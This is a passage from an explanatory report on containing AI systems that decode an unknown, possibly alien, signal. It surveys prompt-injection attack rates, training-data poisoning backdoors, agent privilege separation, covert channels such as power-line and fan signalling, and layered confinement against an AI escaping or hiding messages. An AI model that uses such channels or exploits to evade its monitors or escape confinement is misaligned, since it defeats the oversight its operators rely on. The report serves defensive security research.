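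Prompt injection resembles a buffer overflow in that both can cause a system to treat data as instructions. Engineers can make a processor keep the two apart, but a language model processes both as tokens, without that separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should instead limit the damage it can do.

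A large public competition gives some idea of how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models acted as *agents*, meaning they could use tools such as email, a web browser or a programming environment. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read while working, and usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

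Results depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

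Newer models have done better. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but they are for known kinds of attack and don't show how a model would react to a message in an unfamiliar code.

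### A sender who has never seen human language

The attackers in these tests had great advantages over an alien sender. They wrote in human languages to models that had learned from human writing. In the competition, they could also read the agent's conversation before writing their text, knew which action they needed to trigger, and saw the result immediately. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treated their figures as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. Knowledge of the particular model mattered too. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but failed on every closed model, although other attack strategies worked across several model families.

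A sender who knew nothing about human language could produce a working instruction only by chance. Suppose that an effective instruction is 50 characters long and that as many as 10³⁰ different wordings would work. There are 256⁵⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible strings of 50 bytes, so a random string would work about once in 10⁹⁰ tries. A gigabyte of random data has about 10⁹ places where the instruction could start, so the odds are still only about 1 in 10⁸¹. The length and the number of wordings are guesses, but guesses much more favorable to the sender would not change the conclusion that the sender's ignorance protects the decoder, as it does against Leech's blind attack on a buffer.

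A forger on Earth could write English into a false signal. The English would reveal the hoax, but a team that gave the recording straight to an AI agent might find out too late. It would be even easier to leave the signal alone and publish a web page supposedly explaining it. If the decoder could search the internet for help, it would read the page.

An alien sender could also teach its language first. In McConnell's arithmetic lesson, the reader infers the meaning of a symbol from a few sums. Language models often solve this kind of exercise from the examples in their input, with no change to their weights. A model that had learned the sender's notation might then follow instructions written in it. But those instructions could refer only to things the lesson had defined, such as numbers, comparisons and storage, so the sender couldn't ask for an email account or a file it had no way of knowing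 about.

A more likely problem is that the model would run a program contained in the message. AI agents routinely write code and run it to check their work. If the message described a procedure, a capable agent might translate it into Python and run it to see what the procedure does. This could happen without any person deciding to run the sender's program, and without hostile intent from the sender or the agent. A rule that forbids people to execute received bits would therefore have to cover the decoder's tools as well.

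### When the message becomes training data

If examples in the input are not enough, a team might train a model on the message itself. The model would repeatedly predict the next part of the signal, and the training procedure would adjust its weights to reduce the error. Language models learn human languages in much the same way. But the sender would then have written some of the training data, and could in principle use it to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

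In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the largest experiments so far on how much poisoned data an attack needs. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

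The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned text made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they further trained finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

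This means a team with an unknown signal could not reliably dilute the message's influence by mixing it with a vast amount of human text. The length of the message would not limit the sender much either. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1.7 megabytes at a typical four bytes per token. At Carrigan's rate, that would arrive in less than two and a half minutes.

The study doesn't show that an alien sender could plant a harmful behaviour. The researchers knew how the models processed text, and they demonstrated the behaviour they wanted in a form the models could imitate. An alien sender could demonstrate only patterns in its own symbols, such as one sequence always following another. A model that learned such a pattern would know more about the message, which is the purpose of the training. The sender would have to know about a tool to teach a model to misuse it.

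How long a backdoor lasts is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. They described earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

A model trained entirely on the signal would get all its data from the sender, but it would know no human language and need no tools, so it could do little except predict more of the signal. Training a general-purpose assistant further on the signal and then returning it to other work is riskier. Tests with human text could miss a behaviour that only the sender's symbols trigger. A cautious team would train a separate copy, keep it on the isolated machine, and quarantine its weights along with the recording, since the weights could store parts of the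 message.

### Separating reading from acting

It is safer to assume that an unknown signal may influence the model that reads it, and to give that model nothing dangerous to control. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several systems that enforce such limits outside the language model. Most defences against prompt injection instead try to help the model resist hostile text or to remove the text beforehand, and neither approach suits an unknown signal. David C advised against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In an undeciphered language, nobody could write a list of suspicious phrases to block.

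The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before the interpreter uses any tool, a fixed policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

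Suppose the plan for a signal is to extract the number above each picture and write the numbers to a results file. The message might cause the reading model to return a wrong number, but it could not add a step that sends the file to another computer, because the planning model wrote the plan without seeing the message and the reading model cannot use tools.

This protection reduces what the system can do. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. The loss would probably be greater in decoding, where each step depends on what the last one revealed. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that systems that plan everything in advance are less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, in which an agent must keep adjusting its approach to results. A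 solver of Heller's message could not have planned to look for prime numbers before seeing the page that lists them.

One compromise is to let the reading model experiment freely inside the isolated machine, with tools that only calculate and draw, and to apply strict checks to whatever leaves the machine. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test of a similar division in OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send messages and run commands. Separating the agent that read untrusted text from the agent that held the tools made the system 323 times more resistant to attack. When the reading agent also had to put its output into a format with named fields, no attack in the test succeeded.

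A structured format limits what a message can make the system do, but it doesn't stop the message's content from getting through. In the same experiment, 63.7 per cent of the injected instructions still leaked into the reader's summaries. A program can easily check that a field contains a number within a certain range, or the position of a picture in the recording, but it can't do the same for a page of translated prose. Prose from the decoder should therefore go to people, not to another AI system that has tools.

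### Fluent but false readings

Garrett warned that models trained only on human languages, mathematics and images may impose familiar interpretations on a signal. The output could be fluent and consistent whatever the signal contains, because the model is good at producing such text. These misreadings can happen without an attack, and neither an air gap nor a strict policy on tools would prevent them.

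A decoder can also miss real messages. Megan Li, a doctoral student on the Los Angeles project, told Howells that an AI could appear to solve the search by answering "no" every time, and nobody would notice. A team therefore has to test whether its decoder can tell meaningful signals from meaningless ones.

Researchers can test whether a decoder misses meaning by giving it invented messages with known answers. Astronomers similarly add simulated signals to real telescope data and count how many their software recovers. Such tests are easy to do badly. Croft described a public competition in 2021 in which more than 750 teams built detectors for simulated signals. The organizers had to restart it because information about the test data had leaked, and the winning entry then exploited subtle traces of how they had inserted the signals. A decoder might likewise learn the habits of the people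 who invent its test messages. Even if it succeeded without relying on those habits, the test would show only that it can read the kinds of messages people think of.

To test for false meaning, the team can give the decoder data with no message in it. Random digits are the simplest choice, but a model might reject them because they look unlike the signal. A better control is to cut the real signal into blocks and shuffle them, which keeps the blocks themselves but destroys any meaning that depends on their order. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) uses similar controls, comparing codes that neural networks invent to communicate with each other with shuffled and random messages. If a decoder translates a shuffled signal as fluently as the real one, the fluency comes from the model. The decoder and its settings must be the same in both runs, and the people who judge the translations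 should not know which signal each one came from.

This control can't show that an unread part of the signal is empty. Garrett noted that well-compressed or encrypted data may be practically indistinguishable from noise, so the decoder might correctly report finding no pattern in a passage that contains most of the message.

A decoder that passes these tests could still misread the signal, so the team also needs to test each proposed reading. It can set aside part of the recording before decoding begins, then check whether the reading predicts that part. One page of Heller's message counts upwards in binary, one number to a line. A solver who recognizes the pattern from the first hundred lines can write down the next twenty. The numbers on that page have up to ten binary digits, so a random guess at those twenty lines would be right about once in 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, tries.

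The part of the signal used to test readings has to stay hidden from the model. An AI model can propose thousands of readings in an afternoon. If a wrong reading has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test, a team that tests 10,000 wrong readings against the same passage should expect about one to pass. The team could avoid this by setting aside several passages and using each only once. It would also have to make sure the model had not already seen them, which would be difficult if the signal repeated and other people had posted it online.

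Predicting a signal correctly is better evidence that a model has found the signal's structure than that it has found the meaning. A program could continue a list of primes without any indication of why the sender included it. A longer message makes it easier to rule out wrong meanings, at least in theory. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) describes a simulation with 100,000 candidate translators, only one of them correct. Each sentence eliminates the candidates that turn it into nonsense. If half of all possible translations are nonsense, each sentence removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after 17 sentences fewer than one wrong candidate is left on average.

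That result assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the judges know what the sender would consider nonsense. These assumptions may not hold for an alien message. People studying whales share an ocean and a biology with them, but with an unknown sender the safest common ground is probably mathematics and physics, where a wrong reading can conflict with measurements. For example, the unit of length in Heller's message matches a combination of natural constants to three figures, which would be very unlikely if the solvers had misread the numbers.

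Garrett suggested that people could test other factual claims in a message against nature in the same way, although this might take years. They could check a claim about a planet's mass with only a telescope, but a claim that a device works would be harder to check safely, because the obvious test is to build it.

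## Sandboxes, air gaps and restricted channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center asked how someone could run a program they don't trust without letting it pass on information. In his example, a customer gives private data to a program that belongs to somebody else. Wrong answers would show the customer that the program had done its job badly, but there would usually be no sign that it had secretly sent the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

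A laboratory decoding an unknown signal would want to stop any program in the message from copying itself to other machines, and to stop the decoder from passing on passwords or unreviewed results. It would not need to hide the signal from its sender. The possible ways out are the same ones that Lampson described.

### Three kinds of channel

A *storage channel* is a place where the confined program can write and someone outside can read, such as a temporary file in a shared folder. Lampson thought the operating system could block these fairly easily once its designers had found them all.

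A *legitimate channel* is an output that the program has to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the program's services, which the owner must see. If the program charges $10.37 instead of $10.36, it has sent a little information. A strict format for bills can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more effort.

A *covert channel* carries information although nobody built it for communication. For example, one program can alternate between heavy computation and pauses, and another on the same computer can read the pattern by measuring changes in its own speed. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy described an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. These channels may be slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through as long as the sender has some effect on what the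 receiver observes. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of software that works properly, so fixing software faults won't remove it.

A covert channel also needs a receiver who is listening and knows the code. In Lampson's example, the receiver is the program's owner. A program from another civilization would have no such receiver on Earth, unless a second laboratory had picked up the same repeating signal and was running its own copy. Covert channels are a bigger concern if the signal is a forgery, because a forger on Earth could easily be the receiver.

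Lampson's strictest remedy was *total isolation*, in which the confined program calls no other program. He considered this impractical because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can leak information. A more workable rule lets the confined program call other programs if they are also confined or are trusted. The trusted programs must then block every leak, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

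For legitimate and covert channels he proposed *masking*, in which the customer, rather than the program, decides what goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill in advance, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until the load on the computer matches what the customer specified. If this is too inefficient, the customer can limit how fast a channel carries information and accept a small leak. In a 1975 reply, summarized in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance.

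### Sandboxes and virtual machines

A process sandbox is the weakest of the usual measures, because the decoder still shares a computer with other software. An ordinary program can open a file or use a network only through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and the sandbox filters the program's requests to it. The strictest filter built into Linux permits only four requests: to read from an already open file, write to one, resume after an interruption, and stop. A small decoder written for the purpose could process Heller's message within those limits.

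The kernel enforces the filter, so a fault in the kernel can defeat it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. It notes that researchers were still finding vulnerabilities in established sandboxes.

A *virtual machine*, a program that imitates an entire computer, adds another layer. The decoder runs inside it with its own operating system. If the decoder takes over that operating system, it still controls only the imitated computer. But a fault in the virtual machine's simulated hardware, such as a disk or network card, can let the decoder run code on the real computer. Babcock and colleagues cited recent examples of such faults in leading products.

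They also warned about graphics processors, which share memory with the rest of the computer but lacked the protections of ordinary processors. AI models run mainly on graphics processors or similar chips, so an AI decoder would be harder to confine this way than a conventional one. These protections have improved since 2016, though not completely. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) pointed out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory.

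A formally verified kernel such as seL4 gives better protection than an ordinary one, because the proof of its code rules out buffer overflows and similar faults. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents programs in separate compartments from reading or changing each other's memory. These proofs hold only if the hardware works as its manual describes and devices that can write directly to memory are under control. They also don't cover timing, so a program might still learn something about another compartment from how fast its own work runs.

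The assumption about hardware can fail. Babcock and colleagues mentioned RowHammer, a weakness of some memory chips in which certain patterns of access change the contents of neighbouring cells. The kernel might meet its specification and still lose control of its memory. A laboratory that uses seL4 would therefore need memory chips without this weakness, and would have to check any software outside the kernel separately.

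### A computer of its own

A decoder with its own computer shares no processor, memory or disk with anything else, which removes many of Lampson's channels. According to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), shared resources are the root of covert channels, and sharing them more efficiently increases the risk. Lipner's objection about performance is also much weaker here, because a laboratory with one important signal can afford a dedicated computer.

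A separate computer connected to a network is only as isolated as the firewall and the other machines on the network make it. A wrong setting or a fault in a network service can let a program escape. The computer should hold no passwords that other machines accept, so that taking it over does not also give access to those machines.

The team also has to return the computer to a known state between experiments. Lampson required that a confined program remember nothing from one run to the next. Wiping the disk may not be enough, because disks, network cards and circuit boards contain their own small programs, called *firmware*, which survive the wipe. Babcock and colleagues would never give the confined program access that lets it rewrite firmware. A laboratory unsure of the computer's state could retire it after the experiment, at little cost compared with a radio telescope.

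### Air gaps

An air gap leaves a machine with no network connection, which prevents every attack that needs one. Even a program that has taken complete control of the isolated machine can't contact another machine through the network.

An air gap lasts only if someone removes or disables the machine's wireless equipment and staff don't later connect a cable for convenience. Babcock and colleagues expected that developers might create such connections to get around technical problems. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks that AI companies have to consider.

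Files still have to cross the gap. If someone delivers the recording on a memory stick and takes the same stick back to the office, the stick can carry data both ways. A write-once disc that stays in the room carries data only inwards. A fault in the software that reads the disc could still let an unwanted program run on the isolated machine, but the team already expected that this machine might be compromised.

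### One-way links

A one-way link, or *data diode*, is a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre connects a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other. The sensor can't transmit, so no software fault can reverse the flow. Because the receiving computer can't send back confirmation that the data arrived, the sending computer has to repeat the data or add error-correcting codes, as an interstellar sender would.

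A one-way link is a weaker barrier than an air gap that nothing crosses, but it is safer and more convenient than an air gap with staff carrying memory sticks in both directions. The laboratory could use one link to deliver the recording to the decoder and another to send results to a separate machine for review. If both links were connected to the same outside computer, they would form a two-way connection.

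A one-way link doesn't filter the data it carries, so an inward link can deliver a harmful file and an outward link can deliver a harmful result. According to the engineering magazine Electronic Design, people usually clean and scan data before sending it off an air-gapped network through a data diode. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) calls systems that make controlled connections between isolated networks *cross domain solutions* and advises organizations not to rely on any single product.

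The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues similarly requires all outside data to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic checks look for material that could corrupt or manipulate an AI model. People review whatever the checks flag, and data that fails must stay in quarantine. Thiergart and colleagues conceded that even the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

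The checks would be even less effective on a signal in an undeciphered code. A laboratory would therefore do better to put the decoder inside the staging area and leave it there than to expect to clear the signal for its ordinary systems.

### Shielded rooms

A running computer gives off faint radio waves, and their pattern depends partly on what the computer is doing. An air gap doesn't stop these waves. Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI might communicate through them by adjusting details of its computation, and that the technology to block them existed but was mainly military.

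The shielding is essentially a metal box around the room. Thiergart and colleagues require the walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes demand them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and pipes and cables that pass through the walls must not weaken the barrier. The standard also requires special treatment of the electricity supply, because power lines can carry information out. A common rating for these rooms is 100 decibels, which means they cut the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

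That figure applies to a closed room in good condition. A worn door seal or an unfiltered cable can let much more through, so the owners have to measure the shielding regularly. Radio astronomers have some experience with this, because observatories shield their electronics so that stray emissions don't drown out signals from space. There is good reason not to put the decoder next to a radio telescope, since telescopes are extremely sensitive receivers.

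The shielding adds little protection if the program has no partner outside to communicate with, but it adds more if the signal may be a forgery or if other people nearby are running the same program. It does not stop information from leaving through the screen.

### How much an answer can carry

The decoder is useless unless some result leaves the isolated machine, but the team can choose how much that result is able to say.

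The smallest useful result is a yes or a no, which carries at most one bit, so n answers carry at most n bits. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, enough to single out one word from a large dictionary. Babcock and colleagues credited Yampolskiy with a similar proposal to limit a confined AI to a few multiple-choice questions. An answer chosen from eight options carries at most three bits.

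These limits hold only if nothing else about the answer can vary. If the decoder can also refuse to answer, each question has three possible outcomes and can yield almost 1.6 bits. If the decoder can choose when to answer, and an observer can tell 1,024 moments apart, each answer can carry another ten bits. The team can prevent both leaks with a small trusted program that releases each answer at a fixed time and turns silence into a "no". This is Lampson's masking, because the team controls everything about the channel except the one bit it asked for.

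Yes-or-no answers are most useful to someone who already knows what to ask. A solver who suspects Heller's message is a series of pictures could ask whether a line is longer than 300 digits, then whether it is longer than 400, and soon have the exact length. Someone who hadn't thought of pictures might never ask about line length. Babcock and colleagues thought multiple-choice output would be effective but severely reduce an AI's usefulness.

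A report in a fixed format gives the decoder more room. It might contain one entry for each part of the message, with four fields:

- the type of content, chosen from eight options (3 bits)
- the position of the first digit (21 bits)
- the position of the last digit (21 bits)
- the decoder's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 (3.5 bits)

Seven entries, one for each page of Heller's message, would carry about 340 bits. A simple program outside the isolated system could reject any entry with a number out of range.

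A 3,000-character page of free text, at eight bits per character, takes up 24,000 bits, about 70 times as much as the seven-entry report. One of Heller's pictures takes up 271,763 bits, one for each pixel. Babcock and colleagues warned that an AI could hide messages in its pictures or include data that exploits faults in the software used to view them.

The team could often avoid sending a picture. In Heller's case, the decoder would only have to report the line length, 359, which takes at most 21 bits. A short program outside could then draw the picture from an untouched copy of the recording. With a wrong length, the picture would look like noise, so the decoder would have almost no control over what people saw. This works for simple rules that people can check and write down, but not for a translation or a message that needs billions of steps to unpack.

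Even a very short answer can lead people to do something dangerous. If they ask whether it is safe to connect the machine to a network, a false "yes" takes only one bit and could convince them to connect it. A persuasive AI might also influence people a great deal if it is allowed a few sentences.

### How much a slow leak matters

A laboratory that has closed every channel it knows about may still have a few slow ones. The guide to covert channels in FAS's *The Rainbow Books*, a collection of US government manuals on computer security, covers three ways to handle them: eliminating the channel, limiting its rate or monitoring its use. In criteria issued in the 1980s, the US Department of Defense classed more than 100 bits a second as a high rate and accepted less than one bit a second for most purposes.

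The acceptable leak rate depends on the size of the data that must stay inside. The table shows how long four items would take to leak at constant rates, assuming a perfect channel and a receiver that misses nothing.

| Item | Size in bits | 1 bit a second | 10 bits a second | 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 26 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Payload of the Slammer worm | 3,008 | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
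| Page of text | 24,000 | 7 hours | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One gigabyte | 8 billion | 250 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |

At 10 bits a second, sending a one-gigabyte program out of the isolated machine would take about 25 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take only 26 seconds. At the rate the Defense Department accepted, the key would still take only about four minutes. No practical speed limit protects something that short, so the laboratory should keep passwords and keys for other systems off the isolated machine.

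A leak much smaller than a gigabyte could still be dangerous, because other people might receive the program directly from a repeating signal and need only a page of instructions to run it. The team can reduce the risk by limiting how long the machine runs as well as how fast it can leak. A channel of 10 bits a second carries 288,000 bits, or about 12 pages of text, in an eight-hour day, but only a quarter of a page if the team switches the machine off after ten minutes.

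### Requirements for containing an AI

Lampson's problem was how to stop a program from leaking a customer's data to the program's owner. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied it to an AI that may itself want to get information out and could be much more intelligent than its keepers. The paper proposed a confinement protocol to delay harm while people benefited from the AI's abilities. Yampolskiy thought secure confinement was unlikely to last and hoped mainly to give researchers a little more time.

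Babcock and colleagues had the more limited aim of letting researchers test an AI before they knew whether it was safe. They illustrated the risk of escape with a program trained to get the highest score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found faults in the game that let them run their own code, and an AI would have no reason to avoid these faults. If it used one to raise its score, it might look for similar faults in the console emulator and then in the underlying computer, and so could escape without intending harm.

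They set out six requirements for a container:

- It should block channels that the developers didn't intend.
- It should protect logs and other records from the AI, so that they show what the AI really did.
- It should include checks that stop the AI if it tries to break out, and the AI should be unable to remove them or examine them closely.
- It should give the same result when someone repeats a test with the same input.
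- It should return the hardware to its original state after each test.
- It should keep simultaneous tests from communicating.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but hardly at all with the others, which also matter for decoding. If a team gives one decoder the real signal and another a shuffled copy, the comparison is worthless if the two can exchange information. If a surprising translation can't be repeated from the same recording and settings, nobody can find out where it came from. And a message program that could alter its own logs might look harmless to anyone relying on those logs.

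No mechanism that Babcock and colleagues examined met every requirement, so they recommended using them in layers. A program would have to break through the inner layer before it could attack the next, and alarms in the outer layers could alert the team in the meantime. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) based a similar scheme on safety engineering, including that of the nuclear industry. He described confinement as a poor solution by itself but thought it could stop some dangerous AIs when added to other measures.

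Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of two layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If both rely on the same kernel, a single fault may defeat both, so the second layer adds very little protection. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle by requiring connections between buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.

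Each layer also hampers the work to some degree. Babcock and colleagues called a measure *light* if it is about as easy to use as an ordinary software library, *medium* if it noticeably slows the work, and *heavy* if it severely reduces performance or usefulness. They thought AI research at the time needed only light measures, and that researchers were unlikely to adopt heavier ones, because human-level AI still required breakthroughs. A laboratory with an unknown signal could tolerate heavier measures, at least while nobody else had the recording.

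### Security levels for frontier AI

Recent guidance on isolating advanced AI systems comes mostly from efforts to prevent their theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, covers 38 ways of attacking a developer and defines five levels of security for a model's weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, Level 3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 nation states that have made the developer a priority target.

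Thiergart and colleagues' draft describes what Level 5 might require. They assumed an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. In their design, an air gap surrounds the developer's whole network. Within it, the most valuable models are kept in *weight enclaves*, each in a single building. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there. Experiments written by an AI run elsewhere in the network, on confined machines with few privileges. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area.

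Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who gets past every other defence still has to wait for the weights to come out. At a limit of 100,000 bits a second, copying the weights of a 1,000-gigabyte model would take two and a half years, but the model could still send out four pages of text every second. Thiergart and colleagues stated that this measure assumes the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it.

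That assumption works when an AI decoder's weights need protection, because its translations would be small by comparison, but not when the most dangerous content of a message is its translation. If the decoder worked out how to build a weapon, the instructions might fill only a few pages, which would take about a second to send under the limit.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers a closer equivalent, the ideas and techniques that improve AI systems. A person could pass some of these on in a brief conversation or pick them up from a screen. RAND identified 44 ways such insights might get out and proposed a separate set of five security levels. A decoded design would spread in the same ways. Once people had read it, the laboratory would have to rely on them to keep it secret, as well as on the machine's isolation.

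The guidance also has less on stopping an AI from escaping than on keeping intruders out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged that a model might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, and they expected many of the same defences to help, but their first version includes no measures specific to that threat. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), containment likewise mostly means controlling access to a model, although it can include confining an AI agent. The assessment found that Anthropic's policy at the time gave detailed security measures for its second level. For the third level, which applied to Anthropic's latest models, the policy mostly gave intended outcomes and examples.

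The SL5 Task Force, the organization behind the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Much of that time is needed to construct secure buildings and persuade chip makers to change their designs. A decoding team would need far less space than an AI company and could start with an existing shielded room. But to use a large AI model, it would have to buy the same chips as everyone else.

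## Why the power supply would be separate

*Power separation* means supplying the isolated system from a source that shares no conductors or controls with other equipment. The idea does not seem to have come from SETI. Ćirković suggested to io9 only that SETI equipment be disconnected from other networks, and Turchin proposed a rule against storing a message on any computer with an internet connection. Neither they nor Hippke and Learned asked for a separate electricity supply. Cosmos' *Don't open ET communications, researchers say* describes Carrigan's version of isolation as a "prison" in which people would analyse the message on a single isolated machine.

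The measure is better known among engineers who protect secret communications or design dangerous machinery. They separate power supplies so that nobody can read a computer's activity from its wiring, operators can always switch equipment off, and electrical faults don't spread.

### Information in the power line

A processor draws more current when it is busy than when it is idle, and slightly different amounts for different operations. Anyone who measures the current precisely enough can learn something about the computation.

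Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) that measuring the current a device draws can be enough to reveal a secret key. They recorded the current that smart cards drew while encrypting data with DES, a standard cipher of the time. A single recording showed the cipher's 16 rounds as 16 similar shapes. To find the key, they compared many recordings. They guessed six bits of the key and used the guess to predict one bit that the card would compute during each encryption. They then sorted the recordings into two groups by whether the predicted bit was 0 or 1, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of recordings grows. If the guess is right, a small difference remains at the moment when the card handles that bit.

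A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. Recovering 48 of the digits in eight groups of six takes at most 64 guesses per group, or 512 in total, if each group can be tested separately. The other eight digits have 256 combinations.

This kind of *power analysis* works even if the device's software is harmless. It would be a minor danger to a decoder that holds no keys, but an outsider could still learn when the machine was running and perhaps what kind of work it was doing. Garrett expects that states and companies would compete to be the first to decode and apply a signal's content, so some of them might try it.

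Military agencies had worried about such leaks long before 1999. According to an internal history that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, a Bell Laboratories researcher noticed in 1943 that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. The spikes let him read the message that the machine was encrypting. Bell's engineers recommended filters on power and signal lines, and shielding against emissions through the air.

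The American programme that grew out of this problem is codenamed TEMPEST. Its installation rules divide equipment into *red*, which handles secret information in readable form, and *black*, which handles only encrypted or unclassified information. The rules keep red and black cables apart and, depending on the risk at a site, call for power filters or separate distribution panels. If a laboratory adopted this scheme, the decoder would be red and the laboratory's ordinary office computers would be black.

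A program can also send a message by deliberately varying a computer's power use. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) measured how fast this method could send data out of a computer with no network connection. On the cable feeding a desktop computer, they received 1,000 bits a second without errors. From a server, they received 100 bits a second without errors, but at 500 about a quarter of the bits were wrong. At the main electrical panel, they could read the desktop's signal without errors at only 3 bits a second, and at 10 bits a second 4.2 per cent of the bits were wrong.

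Transmission was slower at the panel mainly because other computers, lights and appliances on the same wiring added their own fluctuations. Distance mattered much less. At 10 bits a second, about 11 of the 256 bits in an encryption key would arrive wrong, so the program would have to repeat the key or add an error-correcting code.

A sandbox would not prevent this leak, because the program needs no special permissions. Running it inside a virtual machine limited the signals it could produce but did not stop them. However, the leak works only if someone outside has attached a probe to the wiring.

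Guri and colleagues considered several defences. Operators can monitor the power line, but they may not be able to tell a faint signal from ordinary noise. They can add random loads at the electrical panel, but this leaves the cable between the panel and the computer unprotected. They can also install filters, but most commercial filters are designed for higher frequencies than those in the experiment. A laboratory that relied on the mains would need to specify a suitable filter and test it, since the usual certificate of electrical compliance does not cover this risk.

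### A switch the system cannot control

Operators also need a way to stop the isolated system that doesn't depend on its software. On most modern computers, a short press of the power button only sends the software a request to shut down. Many servers contain a small management computer that keeps running when the main one is off and can restart it. Some power strips accept commands over a network. A program that had taken control of the computer might be able to interfere with any of these.

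To address a similar problem, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria require enough separation between a reactor's protection system and its ordinary controls that a failure in the controls cannot disable the protection. The protection system must also enter a safe state if it loses power or becomes disconnected. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the control rods above the core. When the current stops, the rods fall in and shut down the reaction. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to work at all times and to override other functions.

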